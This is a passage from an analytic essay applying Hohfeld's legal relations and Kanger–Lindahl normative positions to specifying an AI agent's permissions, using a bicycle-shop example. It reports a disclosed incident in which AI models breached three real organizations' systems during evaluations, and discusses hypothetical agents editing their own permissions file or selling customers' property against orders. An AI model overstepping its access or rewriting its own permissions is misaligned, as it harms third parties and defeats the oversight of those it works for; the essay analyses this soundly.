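A specification should therefore keep both duties on record and deal with the conflict separately. The easiest measure is for the agent to check whether it has already promised a bicycle to someone else before promising it again. If it discovers the conflict too late, it can ask Cleo or Dan for a release, perhaps in return for a discount on another bicycle. If neither agrees, somebody has to choose. Ada could adopt the rule that the first buyer gets the bicycle, or have the agent stop and ask her. Her rule determines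 which duty the agent will breach, but the breach still wrongs the buyer who doesn't get the bicycle. She could also sensibly decide in advance that her own orders give way when they conflict with other people's claims.

### Rights against everyone

Ada's agent and everyone else each owe Ben a duty to leave the stock record alone. His claim against the agent is therefore one of a series, like the landowner's "multital" claims in *Fundamental legal conceptions as applied in judicial reasoning*.

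*Hohfeld Relations and Spielraum for Action* (Lindahl, 2006) traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who imagined two loaves in a baker's shop, one that you have just bought and one that still belongs to the baker. The law protecting each loaf binds everyone except its owner, so the baker has a duty regarding your loaf and you have one regarding his. Ada's shop is in the same position, with Ben's ten bicycles standing next to hers. Her agent may be able to unlock the whole room, but the duties depend on who owns each bicycle, and the agent may not be able to tell that from the bicycles themselves.

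Lindahl describes ownership as a conjunction of claims, privileges, powers and immunities, and perhaps some duties and liabilities. He says this bundle varies so much between, say, land, shares and copyrights that none is common to all property. He cites the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré's list of eleven typical features of ownership, none of which is necessary in every case. "Ben owns it" is therefore a poor instruction for an AI agent unless someone has also written down which relations come with owning that kind of thing.

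Markovich and colleagues show how to write down such relations for privacy. They begin with an undirected formula, that it ought to be the case that a person can keep others from knowing some piece of information. This expresses no right yet, because nobody in particular has to do anything about it. They then add the state, which owes each person a duty to make rules, and then a company on which the state imposes a duty toward that person to let her control who has access. To express a right against everyone, they join the relations with "and", one for each other party. In the notation used here, Ben's claim about his record becomes:

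- Duty(Ada, Ben, Ada leaves the record alone) ∧ Duty(Cleo, Ben, Cleo leaves the record alone) ∧ Duty(Dan, Ben, Dan leaves the record alone) ∧ …

Privileges can also be treated as separate relations, one with each person. Ben owes Ada no duty to tell her what he has in stock, owes Cleo no such duty, and so on. If a tax inspector can demand the figures, Ben has no privilege to withhold them from the inspector, but he keeps his privileges against everyone else.

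Markovich and colleagues reject the criticism that Hohfeld's two-party relations suit contracts but not ownership. The conjunction of individual duties is a good logical answer to it, but it requires a finite list of parties. If someone opens a new shop and starts another AI agent, the formula contains no duty for either new party until someone extends it. A practical system would do better to store a general rule with a list of exceptions, such as "everyone except Ben", and generate individual duties as needed.

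### Permission from one party

Permission from one party gives a privilege against that party only. If Ben tells Ada's agent that it may alter the record, he removes one duty from the conjunction, and the agent gains a privilege toward him. Cleo still has a duty to leave the record alone, and the agent still has whatever duties it owes to other people.

An owner's permission waives only the duties owed to the owner. Suppose Ben asks the agent to add three expensive bicycles to his record because he wants to claim for them on his insurance. He has agreed to the change, so the agent doesn't wrong him by making it. But he can't waive the insurer's claim not to be deceived. Ada couldn't waive it either, because her permission would cover only the duties that the agent owes to her. The same limit applies to AI developers. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our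 cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that its models breached the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. No permission from Anthropic could have released anyone from duties to those organizations.

Sometimes the victim's permission is not enough. Markovich analyses criminal law as giving everyone a claim against everyone else that they not commit a felony. She sees support for this in American criminal trials, which are brought in the name of "the People" rather than the victim. On this analysis, Ben could waive his own claim but not everyone else's. His consent would still matter for a crime that requires a lack of consent, such as theft, because there would then be no crime for others to complain of.

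The timing of permission matters too. If Ben agrees before the agent alters his record, the agent has a privilege and does him no wrong. If he finds out afterwards and lets it go, he gives up his claim to compensation, but the agent has still breached its duty. So an agent that correctly predicts that Ben won't mind still lacks his permission and should ask him.

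## Powers and immunities over legal relations

When Ben agrees that Ada's agent may alter his stock record, he exercises a power by ending the agent's duty to him not to alter it. Hohfeld introduced powers by distinguishing two ways legal relations change. Some changes come from facts that nobody controls, as when Ben dies of an illness and his heirs inherit the shop. Others come from facts under somebody's control, and the person whose "volitional control is paramount" has the power to make the change. Hohfeld offered this only as an approximate explanation, because he thought a closer analysis "might seem metaphysical rather than useful".

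Let C be a change that x might make to one of y's legal positions. We can then define the other three terms from power:

- Liability(y, x, C) ↔ Power(x, y, C)
- Disability(x, y, C) ↔ ¬Power(x, y, C)
- Immunity(y, x, C) ↔ ¬Power(x, y, C)

C stays the same throughout, without the inner negation that a privilege needs, so a program can copy this half of Hohfeld's table literally.

### Offer and acceptance, step by step

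Suppose Ada emails Ben an offer to sell him her old repair stand for $200.

1. Before the email, Ben can't make Ada owe him a stand by writing "I accept". He has a disability and she has an immunity.
2. The offer gives Ben that power and Ada the matching liability. Neither of them owes the other anything yet.
3. Ada can still revoke the offer, which would return them both to step 1.
4. If Ben accepts first, Ada has a duty to deliver the stand and Ben has a duty to pay. Ada can't cancel the sale alone, since she has no power to release herself from a duty she owes to Ben.

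At step 2, Ada is better described as having a liability to incur a duty than as having a conditional duty to deliver the stand if Ben accepts, because she can't yet breach anything. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick described promising in terms of a "conditional obligation", but Kramer argues in *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences* that this is a liability to incur an obligation, not an obligation itself.

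Hohfeld made the same correction about innkeepers, in response to a textbook writer who was puzzled by their supposed duty to serve every member of the public. He thought an innkeeper owes a traveller nothing until the traveller asks for a room in the proper way and offers to pay, which creates the duty. An innkeeper who goes out of business before receiving such a request wrongs none of the people who might have made one.

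Hohfeld also distinguished an offer from the legal relation it creates. The offer ends when the other party receives it, but that party's power to accept "remains open." An AI agent therefore can't determine from a log entry reading "offer sent, Monday" whether Ben can still bind Ada on Thursday by accepting her offer. It needs a separate record of whether his power still exists.

A liability can be welcome. Kramer gives the example of being liable to receive gifts from a rich and generous cousin. In Hohfeld's example, the owner of a watch has the power to abandon it, so everyone else is liable to acquire a privilege of picking it up and a power to become its owner by doing so.

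### Power, permission and practical ability

"Can" is as ambiguous as "permitted" and may also refer to practical ability, since "the agent can sell the bicycle" might mean only that it has access to the checkout. Makinson, in *On the formal representation of rights relations*, used marriage to separate these meanings, since someone may have the power to marry a couple without permission or opportunity to do so. For example, a priest's church might forbid him to marry couples of different faiths but recognize the marriage if he goes ahead. He then has the power without the permission, and if no such couple comes to him, he also lacks the opportunity. Lindahl and Reidhav's *Legal Power* (2017) also defines legal power as distinct from both permissibility and practical ability.

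In the table, "permission" means a privilege toward everyone whom the act affects. For now, the agent's acts count as Ada's.

| Legal power | Permission | Practical ability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ada tells the agent to sell one of her own bicycles and gives it access to the checkout. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The agent sells a bicycle that Ben left for repair, in a place where the law protects the buyer. |
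| Yes | Yes | No | Ada authorizes the agent to accept a supplier's offer, but its internet connection fails. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The agent sends an acceptance after the offer has lapsed. It wrongs nobody and creates no contract. |
| No | No | Yes | The agent writes "sold to Ada" next to every bicycle in Ben's stock record. |

Markovich reports Makinson's observation that someone who acts without permission has to expect a sanction, whereas someone who acts without power fails to perform the act at all. Similarly, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noted that legislators who vote against a bill don't disobey the rule that requires a majority, and if the bill fails, there is no new law. Ada's log should therefore distinguish a late acceptance from a breach of duty, because the agent can ask for a new offer after a late acceptance but may have to compensate someone for a breach.

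Kramer thinks Hart drew the contrast between nullity and sanctions too sharply. A rule that contracts with children are void, for example, partly serves to deter adults from exploiting them. But the rule deters only those who want the contract to be valid. It would not deter an AI agent that counts completed checkouts as successes whether or not the customer becomes the owner.

### The sale of Ben's ten bicycles

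A buyer normally gets only the title that the seller had. Section 2-403(2) of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commerce that US states have enacted with variations, makes an exception. In the version in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Power to transfer; good faith purchase of goods; "entrusting"*, a merchant who deals in goods of a certain kind, and to whom someone entrusts such goods, has a power to pass on the entruster's rights in them to a buyer in ordinary course of business. Applied to act 3, the rule works as follows:

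1. Ben leaves his ten bicycles with Ada. "Entrusting" includes any delivery, so leaving them for repair is enough. Ada also sells bicycles, so she is the right kind of merchant. The rule wouldn't apply if she only repaired them.
2. Ada now has a power over Ben's title, and Ben has the matching liability. She still owes him a duty not to sell. If the repair ticket reads "not for sale", it confirms her duty but leaves her power intact, because the statute disregards any conditions that the parties agreed on.
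3. The agent sells the bicycles to Cleo. She has to buy them in good faith and in the ordinary course, without knowing that the sale violates somebody else's rights, according to a definition that an official comment in the D.C. Code quotes.
4. Cleo takes the bicycles away.
5. Ben's title passes to Cleo. He now owes her a duty to leave the bicycles alone, and he has a claim against Ada for compensation.

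The result is the same even if selling the bicycles amounts to larceny. But Cleo gets only the rights that Ben had. If someone had stolen one of the bicycles from Eva before Ben bought it, Eva's title would survive the sale.

Some courts had held that a buyer "takes possession" (step 4) when the seller sets the goods aside and agrees to hold them for her. The Permanent Editorial Board for the Uniform Commercial Code's *Buyer in Ordinary Course of Business* (2025) rejects this reading. If Cleo pays online on Thursday and leaves the bicycles in Ada's shop until Saturday, she doesn't yet take them free of Ben's rights, unless she has a separate right under the Code to recover them from Ada. The Board mainly addressed lenders who have a security interest in a seller's stock, but it applies the same analysis to people who entrust goods. One of its reasons was that the buyer would otherwise have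 greater rights against the lender than against the seller. So if Ben discovers the sale on Friday, he may be able to get his bicycles back. By Sunday he probably can't, and if Cleo has resold them to Dan by then, Dan gets her good title too.

The drafters justify the rule in their comments by saying that the purpose of goods in a merchant's inventory is "to be turned into cash by sale", so consignors and lenders have no reason to complain. This doesn't apply to Ben, who wanted his bicycles repaired, but the drafters covered people like him too, in the interest of "simplicity and sense". A better reason for covering them is that Cleo can't tell by looking which of the bicycles in the shop belong to Ada, whereas Ben chose to leave his there.

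### Forbidding the sale and making it ineffective

Suppose Ada instructs her agent never to sell a customer's bicycle. If it sells Ben's to Cleo anyway, it disobeys Ada and wrongs Ben, but Cleo still becomes the owner. Ada can't remove a buyer's legal protection by giving instructions to her own software. Ben can only claim money, and he may get very little if Ada is bankrupt.

If the sale had no legal effect, Ben would still own the bicycles and could demand them from Cleo, who would have to seek a refund from Ada. A prohibition leaves Ben at risk of losing the bicycles, while a disability shifts the risk to the buyer. A designer who wants to protect Ben should therefore prefer a disability, but one who also cares about Cleo will have reservations.

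Ben can create the disability by choosing a repairer who sells no bicycles. He could also tie a tag reading "Ben's property, in for repair, not for sale" to each bicycle. A buyer who has read the tag knows the sale violates Ben's rights, so she isn't a buyer in ordinary course. The same words on the repair ticket in Ada's drawer would not help, because Cleo never sees the ticket.

Ben can lose his bicycles even if a sale is void. The agent could unlock the door for someone who rides off on one, and Ben would still have title to the bicycle but be unable to find it. Ada can prevent this by keeping the key to the repair room herself. On the Board's reading, the lock also stops most buyers from acquiring title, since they can't take possession. The lock and the tags would protect Ben better than another line in the agent's instructions, but he also needs the duty as grounds for compensation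 if the lock and the tags both fail.

### Records that create a holding and records that describe one

In act 2, if the agent changes the number of bicycles in Ben's stock record from 10 to 0, Ben still owns ten bicycles. The agent wrongs him by altering the record, because it is one of his holdings, but the record is only evidence of what else he owns. Similarly, a forged deed normally transfers no land, even if it convinces everybody who reads it.

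In England's land register, by contrast, changing the entry for an owner generally changes who has the legal title, even if a forged transfer led to the change, although the registry or a court can sometimes correct the mistake. The difference depends on what Markovich and others call "counts-as" rules, under which one act counts as another in a certain context. For example, a registrar's words count as marrying a couple. An entry in the English register counts as making someone the owner, but no rule makes typing "0" into Ben's record count as disposing of his bicycles.

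Token ledgers are harder to classify. Suppose a thief steals Ben's cryptographic key and moves his tokens to an address that only the thief controls. If the law treats the ledger as evidence of ownership, Ben still owns the tokens, even though the thief has them. If it treats the ledger entry as ownership itself, Ben has lost his title and needs a court to order the thief to transfer the tokens back. In both cases the software accepts the thief's key and refuses Ben's, so an AI agent can't tell who owns a token just by checking which key works.

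Changing mere evidence can also lead to a change in legal relations. If Ben's website automatically sells whatever the record lists as in stock, and the agent changes a bicycle's stock count from 0 to 10, customers may be able to buy bicycles that Ben doesn't have. The edit may give every visitor to the site a power to bind Ben to a contract, even though the edit itself transfers nothing.

Whoever gives an agent access to a database should therefore find out which entries create legal positions and which only describe them. This matters for corrections too. If the agent corrects a wrong number in a stock record, with Ben's permission, it only makes the record accurate. If it corrects the owner's name in a register whose entries confer title, it transfers title from one person to another.

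### Is damaging a bicycle the exercise of a power?

Suppose the agent makes a motorized stand clamp one of Ben's bicycles until the frame bends. Ada now owes Ben compensation. A voluntary act has changed legal relations, so on Hohfeld's explanation the agent, or Ada, seems to have exercised a power. Kramer agrees that this follows from Hohfeld's broad conception. On that conception, lawbreakers exercise powers when they make themselves liable to arrest and give the police new powers and liberties.

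This would make "power" a much less useful word in a specification. Ada couldn't truthfully tell Ben that her agent had no power over his legal positions unless the agent was unable to damage anything. She would also have to list "bending frames" next to "accepting offers" among the agent's powers.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a narrower test, under which an act exercises a normative power only if part of the reason for recognizing the normative change is that it is desirable for people to be able to make such changes by such acts if they want to. Accepting an offer passes, since it is useful for people to be able to bind themselves. Bending a frame fails because the law makes Ada pay so that Ben doesn't bear the loss, not because it is desirable for people to be able to take on debts by breaking things.

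Raz's test gives a less obvious answer for the sale to Cleo. The rule is meant to protect buyers, not to help merchants sell their customers' bicycles, so Ada may lack the power that the statute explicitly gives her. Perhaps the power is Cleo's, because it is desirable for shoppers to be able to become owners by paying for goods. Ben loses his bicycles whoever holds the power, so he can't use the test to work out what to guard against.

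According to Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, Raz also held that a normative power produces its change "normatively" rather than "causally". Pruss suggests that making a promise partly *constitutes* the obligation to keep it. This is plausible, but bending the frame also seems to partly constitute Ada's debt to Ben, so constitution alone can't separate the two cases. *Normative Powers, Agency, and Time* distinguishes changing norms directly from changing the facts that give people reasons. The bent frame then looks like a change of facts to which an existing rule about compensation applies. But a promise could also be described as a new fact to which the rule about keeping promises applies.

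Other philosophers disagree about the foundations of these powers. Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers*, argues that people can create reasons by an act of will, without communicating it, and that appeals to values or human interests don't adequately explain how. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, argues against the idea of natural normative powers. The dispute matters little to Ada, because her power over Ben's title comes from a statute and she has it whatever the truth about promises. Even if people can create reasons by an act of will, an agent shouldn't treat Ben's unspoken wishes as changes in its duties, because it can't verify them.

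A test based on intention is easier to apply. Kramer quotes Visa Kurki's definition of a legal competence, on which the holder acts in order to bring about a legal result, and the result depends partly on the fact that the holder acted for that purpose. Lindahl and Reidhav require the person to *manifest* an intention to achieve the effect, and they contrast this with a "direct effect". Ada owes compensation for the frame whether or not anyone wanted her to, so bending it exercises no power. The sale to Cleo does, because it wouldn't be a sale if nobody had appeared to intend one. For an AI agent, the manifested intention is the better choice, since Cleo can read the order confirmation but has no access to the agent's purposes. (Whether that intention is Ada's or the agent's own is a matter for the law of agency.)

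Under the narrower definition, a list of an agent's powers no longer covers every way the agent can change Ben's legal positions. If the agent sends one of his bicycles to be melted down, his ownership ends because the bicycle no longer exists. His immunity against unauthorized transfers remains intact but doesn't prevent this loss. A specification therefore needs duties not to cause damage as well as limits on powers.

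### Powers over powers

A power is itself a legal position, so another power can create it, change it or end it. Hohfeld analysed agency in this way. A principal has the power to give a legal agent powers, and takes on the matching liabilities by doing so. If Ada authorizes her AI agent to accept suppliers' offers of up to $500, there are three levels:

1. Ada has a duty to pay a supplier.
2. The agent has the power to create that duty by accepting the supplier's offer.
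3. Ada has the power to grant or withdraw the agent's power.

A power at the second level doesn't imply one at the third. If the agent starts a second AI agent and passes on the job of buying parts, the second agent can bind Ada only if she also gave the first a power to delegate. She should state explicitly whether the first agent has that power, because software can copy a password to a new program much faster than she can find out about it.

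As long as Ada can revoke the authorization, the agent has a liability to lose its power. Revocation may not protect her from suppliers who haven't heard of it, since they can sometimes rely on the agent's apparent authority. Cancelling the agent's password removes its practical ability to log in, but doesn't necessarily revoke the authorization. Ada can't revoke every power she has granted. For example, if Ben has bought an option on the repair stand, he has an immunity against her withdrawing the option before it expires.

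Immunities can also be lost when property changes hands. Hohfeld collected cases about railroads with tax exemptions. In *Morgan v. Louisiana* (1876), the US Supreme Court held that a railroad's exemption did not pass to the buyer at a foreclosure sale. In 1889, a Texas court instead treated an exemption as attached to the property, whoever owned it. Suppose Ada grants Ben an immunity against any release of his bicycles without his signature, and Ben then sells his business to Eva. Unless the agreement covers such a sale, the agent can't determine whether a release needs Eva's signature.

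The difference between forbidding an act and making it ineffective also applies to amending rules. If Ada promises Ben never to drop the signature rule, she has a duty not to change it. She still has the power to change it, so the new rule takes effect even though she has breached her duty. If the agreement allows changes only with Ben's consent, she has a disability, and any change she attempts without it has no effect. Constitutions use this second method. As Kramer notes, the First Amendment gives Americans an immunity against Congress removing certain liberties, which goes further than a duty on Congress not to try.

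An AI agent that can edit its own permissions file has the highest level of practical ability. Adding the line "may release Ben's bicycles without a signature" gives it no privilege toward Ben and no legal power over his title, but any program that reads the file will act on the new line and open the repair room. Ada should therefore give the agent read-only access to the file, and Ben should ask who else can edit it.

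## The Kanger–Lindahl types of normative position

Whoever writes the agent's permissions file could use a list of every entry it might contain. The words "permitted", "obligatory" and "prohibited" are too few to describe the agent's position on even a single line r in Ben's stock record, such as "one red touring bicycle". The entry "adding r: permitted", for example, leaves open whether the agent may delete r afterwards. The Swedish logician Stig Kanger devised a method for generating a complete list, and Lars Lindahl refined it in 1977. Each item on the list is a *normative position*, a complete and consistent specification of which acts of given parties toward a state of affairs are obligatory or permitted.

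### O, P and E

The state of affairs here is F, "Ben's stock record contains entry r". Kanger's language puts three operators in front of statements like F:

- OA: it is obligatory that A.
- PA: it is permitted that A. This is short for ¬O¬A, "it is not obligatory that A be false".
- EₐA: party a sees to it that A.

Let a be Ada's AI agent and x be Ben. EₐF specifies a party and a result but no method, so it is true whether the agent itself types r into the record or gets another program to do so. The agent need not have intended the result.

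A negation can go on either side of E. ¬EₐF means that the agent does not see to it that the record contains r, which is true whenever the agent is switched off. Eₐ¬F means that the agent sees to it that the record does *not* contain r, for example by deleting the entry. Sergot suggests Eₐ¬EₐF for refraining in a stronger sense than not acting. It means that the agent sees to it that it does not see to F.

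Three axioms do most of the work:

1. What a party sees to is true: EₐA → A.
2. Nothing impossible is obligatory: ¬O⊥, where ⊥ is any contradiction.
3. Obligations combine: (OA ∧ OB) → O(A ∧ B).

O(A ∧ B) also implies OA and OB, and logically equivalent statements can replace each other after O or E. It follows that if A logically implies B, then OA implies OB and PA implies PB. Whatever is obligatory is also permitted, because if OA and O¬A were both true, they would combine into an obligation to make A both true and false, which axiom 2 excludes.

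Sergot concedes that the rules for combining and splitting obligations are simplistic, but considers them fairly harmless for this purpose. They are harmless when only one party is involved, but less so when there are two.

### Kanger's six types for one party

Kanger's method is to write down every basic statement about a party and F, affirm or deny each one, and keep the combinations that are consistent. For the agent there are four basic statements:

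- OEₐF: it must see to it that r is in the record.
- OEₐ¬F: it must see to it that r is not in the record.
- PEₐF: it may see to it that r is in the record.
- PEₐ¬F: it may see to it that r is not in the record.

Affirming or denying each gives sixteen combinations. If OEₐF is true, it settles the other three statements. PEₐF is true, because whatever is obligatory is permitted. PEₐ¬F is false, because an agent that sees to F makes F true and so cannot also be seeing to its opposite. OEₐ¬F is then false too. In the same way, OEₐ¬F settles everything once it is true. If neither obligation holds, the two permissions can be true or false independently, which gives four more combinations. That leaves six:

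| Type | Formula | The agent's position on entry r |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | PEₐF ∧ PEₐ¬F | It may put r in and may take r out. |
| K2 | ¬PEₐF ∧ ¬PEₐ¬F | It may do neither. |
| K3 | OEₐF | It must put r in. |
| K4 | PEₐF ∧ P¬EₐF ∧ ¬PEₐ¬F | It may put r in but need not, and may not take r out. |
| K5 | OEₐ¬F | It must take r out. |
| K6 | ¬PEₐF ∧ PEₐ¬F ∧ P¬Eₐ¬F | It may take r out but need not, and may not put r in. |

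("Put in" and "take out" are loose translations of "see to it that F" and "see to it that not-F".)

David Makinson calls such combinations "maxi-conjunctions", because any further basic statement added to one would either repeat or contradict part of it. No two of the six can hold together, since any two differ on at least one basic statement. One of them must always hold, since every basic statement is either true or false. The entry "adding r: permitted" fits K1, K3 and K4, so it leaves three possible types for the agent's position.

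### Pairing the agent with Ben

Ben also has one of the six types with regard to his record, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs to consider. Ten of them are inconsistent. Suppose the agent must see to it that the record contains r:

1. The agent's obligation is OEₐF.
2. What the agent sees to is true, so EₐF implies F, and therefore OF.
3. If F is true, Ben has not seen to it that F is false, so F implies ¬Eₓ¬F.
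4. From 2 and 3, O¬Eₓ¬F. This is the same as ¬PEₓ¬F, so Ben may not take r out.

K3 for the agent therefore excludes K1, K5 and K6 for Ben, each of which allows him to take r out. K5 for the agent excludes K1, K3 and K4 for Ben, each of which allows him to put r in. Reversing the parties gives six more exclusions, but two of them (K3 with K5, and K5 with K3) have already been counted. Removing the ten inconsistent pairs leaves Kanger's 26 "atomic types".

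One of the 26 describes a sensible arrangement for Ada's shop. The agent may add r but not remove it, which is K4, and Ben may do either, which is K1:

PEₐF ∧ P¬EₐF ∧ ¬PEₐ¬F ∧ PEₓF ∧ PEₓ¬F

The last part, PEₓ¬F, allows Ben to delete r as soon as the agent adds it, or to prevent the agent from adding it. To protect the agent's permission, Ada and Ben would have to replace PEₓ¬F with its negation, and then Ben would no longer be free to remove an entry from his own record.

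It is less clear that the theory should exclude all ten of the other pairs. Ada might order the agent to make sure that r is in the record at noon, while Ben remains free to delete r then. In this common situation, the agent owes Ada a duty and Ben owes nobody a duty to help. But the situation pairs K3 with K1, so it is contradictory by the argument above.

The exclusion makes sense if O refers to the demands of a single rulebook. A service contract that required the agent to keep r in the record and also allowed Ben to take it out would be badly drafted, and a program that could detect this would be useful. But when the obligation comes from Ada's orders and the permission from Ben's ownership, nothing is wrong with the rules, and the agent may simply fail at its task.

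### Lindahl's seven types

Kanger's type K1 covers two positions that a lawyer would want to distinguish. In Lindahl's example, a judge may see to it that a prisoner is imprisoned and may see to it that he is not, but must do one or the other. A neighbour who may put up a fence or take it down may also do neither. Both positions are of type K1 because none of Kanger's basic statements is about whether a person may do neither.

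Lindahl therefore starts from three mutually exclusive acts:

- EₐF: the agent sees to it that F.
- Eₐ¬F: the agent sees to it that not-F.
- PassₐF: the agent is passive about F, which is short for ¬EₐF ∧ ¬Eₐ¬F.

Exactly one of these is true at any time. Each is either permitted or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The combination in which none is permitted is inconsistent, because three obligations to avoid all the possible acts would combine into an obligation to do the impossible. The other seven are Lindahl's types:

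| Type | May see to F? | May see to not-F? | May be passive? | Kanger's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | K1 |
| T2 | Yes | No | Yes | K4 |
| T3 | Yes | Yes | No | K1 |
| T4 | No | Yes | Yes | K6 |
| T5 | Yes | No | No | K3 |
| T6 | No | No | Yes | K2 |
| T7 | No | Yes | No | K5 |

The judge has T3 and the neighbour has T1. Lindahl's table is also easier to use than Kanger's formulas, since a user specifies a position by answering three yes-or-no questions, at least one of them with "yes".

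Lindahl (1977), in *Individualistic Two-Agent Types*, extended these types to pairs of parties. Of the 7 × 7 = 49 pairs, some are inconsistent for the same reason as Kanger's. T5 for one party excludes the four types that let the other see to not-F, and T7 excludes the four that let the other see to F. Counting these exclusions from both sides and removing the two duplicates gives 14 inconsistent pairs, so 35 remain. The arrangement in Ada's shop, with T2 for the agent and T1 for Ben, is one of the 35.

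### What the two may do together

Separate types for the agent and Ben don't settle which *combinations* of acts are permitted. If PA and PB are both true, P(A ∧ B) may still be false, just as two people may each be allowed to take the last slice of cake without both being allowed to take it. Lindahl dealt with this by starting from joint acts. Three acts for each party give nine combinations, but the agent and Ben cannot succeed in seeing to opposite results, so only seven are possible. Each of the seven is either permitted or not, and at least one must be, which gives 2⁷ − 1 = 127 joint types. (Sergot gets 255 by also distinguishing whether F is true when both parties are passive.)

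If the agent has T2 and Ben has T1, only three of the seven questions have answers:

| The agent | Ben | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Sees to F | Sees to F | Open |
| Sees to F | Is passive | Open |
| Is passive | Sees to F | Open |
| Is passive | Is passive | Open |
| Is passive | Sees to not-F | Yes |
| Sees to not-F | Is passive | No |
| Sees to not-F | Sees to not-F | No |

The answers to the open questions are partly constrained. For example, because the agent may see to F, at least one of the first two rows must be permitted. Eight of the 127 joint types satisfy these constraints, and the pair T2 and T1 does not distinguish among them.

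The difference matters when a new bicycle arrives and somebody has to decide whether r belongs in the record. Ada and Ben might want to forbid the fourth row, in which neither deals with it, while allowing each to leave the job to the other. The agent's entry would still read "may be passive", and so would Ben's. If each relied on that entry and did nothing, they would break the joint rule even though neither had exceeded an individual permission.

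A two-person rule causes the opposite problem. Suppose the agent may delete r only together with Ben, so that the last row is permitted and the one above it is not. If the agent and Ben both see to it that r is gone, then the agent sees to it, so permission for the joint act implies PEₐ¬F. The agent's individual type can no longer be T2. If it may also add r or do nothing, its type is T1, the same as that of an agent that may delete r without Ben. So a permissions file with one entry for the agent and another for Ben cannot express the two-person rule.

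Sergot makes much the same point against Lindahl, who described John as someone who may neither bring about nor prevent the painting of his neighbour's house. Sergot thinks it more likely that there are permitted circumstances in which John and his neighbour both bring it about that the house is white, in which case John may bring it about.

### What counts as seeing to it

The counts depend only on the axioms, which constrain E very little. Anyone who builds an agent needs to know more about E, because "sees to it that the record contains r" might mean only adding r or might also include keeping an entry that is already there.

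Hjelmblom (2014), in *Normative Positions within Norm-Regulated Transition System Situations*, examined what happens to the types under each reading in systems where one party acts at a time and each act has a definite result. In such a system, an act has one of four outcomes for r: r stays in the record, is added to it, is removed from it, or stays out of it.

On the narrow reading, the agent sees to F only when it makes r appear. T5, the obligation to see to F, then forbids the other three changes. If r is already in the record when the agent starts work, every act is forbidden, including doing nothing. T3 also gives odd results. It forbids leaving things as they were, so Lindahl's judge would have to free everyone in prison and imprison everyone who was free.

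On the wider reading, the agent sees to F whenever r is in the record after it has acted. T5 then makes sense, since it forbids only acts that leave the record without r. But Hjelmblom found that this reading could not distinguish T3 from T1, so it has no separate type for the judge's position, which was Lindahl's reason for adding a seventh type.

"Passive" also becomes ambiguous on the wider reading. Jan Odelstad, whose work Hjelmblom builds on, noticed that an agent could avoid aiming at either result by always reversing what it finds, deleting r if it is there and adding it if not. This agent has no settled policy of seeing to F or to not-F, but it doesn't leave the record alone either. Hjelmblom therefore replaces passivity with two options, "leave" and "oppose".

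For the agent in Ada's shop, both readings allow a sensible rule for T2, which forbids only the change from a record with r to one without it. But the formula ¬PEₐ¬F doesn't by itself specify that change. Sergot describes a car park whose gatekeeper may keep a banned car out but may not remove it once it has parked. The same formula describes both acts, since in each the gatekeeper sees to it that the car is not parked. Similarly, Ben might want the agent to block suspicious new entries without deleting old ones. That rule would have to refer to the record before and after the act, and E and F alone can't express times.

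### From a type to a rule

A type describes a party's position in one situation, but a permissions file has to cover many. Sergot suggests rules of the form "if *conditions*, then *normative position*". Ada could write that the agent has T2 toward the entry "repaired" if the mechanic has finished with a bicycle, and otherwise T6, which means it must leave the entry alone.

Odelstad and Boman (2004), in *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, used rules of this kind in a design for artificial agents. Their example is a team of robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid. Each robot has a protected area of nine squares around it, and the rules limit how far a robot may move into another's area. For instance, no robot may move so that its area completely overlaps another's. Each robot chooses the move whose outcome it prefers, but only from the moves the rules permit, so it can't break a rule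 to collect more waste, however much more it would collect.

Hjelmblom tested a similar system on an example with two neighbouring estates. Alice owns Whiteacre and Bob owns Blackacre. Alice has T1 toward the colour of her own house, T6 toward the colour of Bob's, and T4 toward a fence around both estates, so she may prevent the fence but not put it up. Her available acts are painting her house white, painting it black, building the fence, and doing nothing. The rules forbid only building the fence, as Hjelmblom intended.

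This system permits whatever the rules don't forbid, so if the author forgets to write a rule about Bob's garden, Alice may dig it up. The list of types is complete for each state of affairs the author includes, but the method doesn't identify which states of affairs to include.

### Rights or duties?

Kanger presented his types as a theory of rights and gave his basic statements names that look like Hohfeld's. Lewis, in *Rights to Rights*, restates four of them in plain words. Applied to Ben's rights against the agent, they are:

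| Kanger's name | Formula | Meaning | Nearest term in Hohfeld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | OEₐF | The agent must see to F. | Claim that the agent act |
| Immunity | O¬Eₐ¬F | The agent must not see to not-F. | Claim that the agent refrain |
| Power | PEₓF | Ben may see to F. | Privilege of acting |
| Freedom | P¬Eₓ¬F | Ben need not see to not-F. | Privilege of refraining |

All four concern conduct. Sergot calls some of the names unfortunate, and "power" is especially misleading, since it names a privilege and not a power in Hohfeld's sense. "Immunity" can be just as misleading. Let F now be "Ben owns the ten bicycles". The agent must not see to it that he loses them, so Ben has an immunity in Kanger's sense. But he has a liability in Hohfeld's sense, because a sale to Cleo could still make her the owner. He would therefore be unwise to rely on a contract that used "immunity" in Kanger's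 sense.

Lewis shows that the language can describe permissions to change other people's duties. For instance, PEₓOEₐF means that Ben may see to it that the agent is obliged to see to F. This is closer to Hohfeld's powers, but it describes only what Ben is *allowed* to change. Describing whether his attempt would be legally effective requires a separate logic of legal power.

Because Kanger's O has no direction, the formulas also leave out the counterparty. Kanger defines "Ben has a claim against the agent that F" as OEₐF, which does not include Ben, so Cleo, Dan and any stranger would have the same claim. Markovich quotes Makinson, who calls Hohfeld's theory "resolutely relational", and notes that this relational aspect is almost completely missing from Kanger's and Lindahl's theories.

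Lewis found a related fault in O itself. If "it is obligatory that A" means that A is true in every ideal world, where everyone fulfils all their obligations, then OEₐF can be true even when the agent has no obligation. Suppose Ada has promised Ben to order the agent to add r. In every ideal world she gives the order and the agent obeys, so OEₐF is true. In the actual world she never gives it, so the agent has done nothing wrong by not adding r.

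The same fault in P is more dangerous. Ben is free to give the agent permission to delete r, but he hasn't done so. In some ideal world he gives permission and the agent deletes r, so PEₐ¬F is true. A program that used this definition would treat the agent as permitted to do anything that somebody was free to permit it to do.

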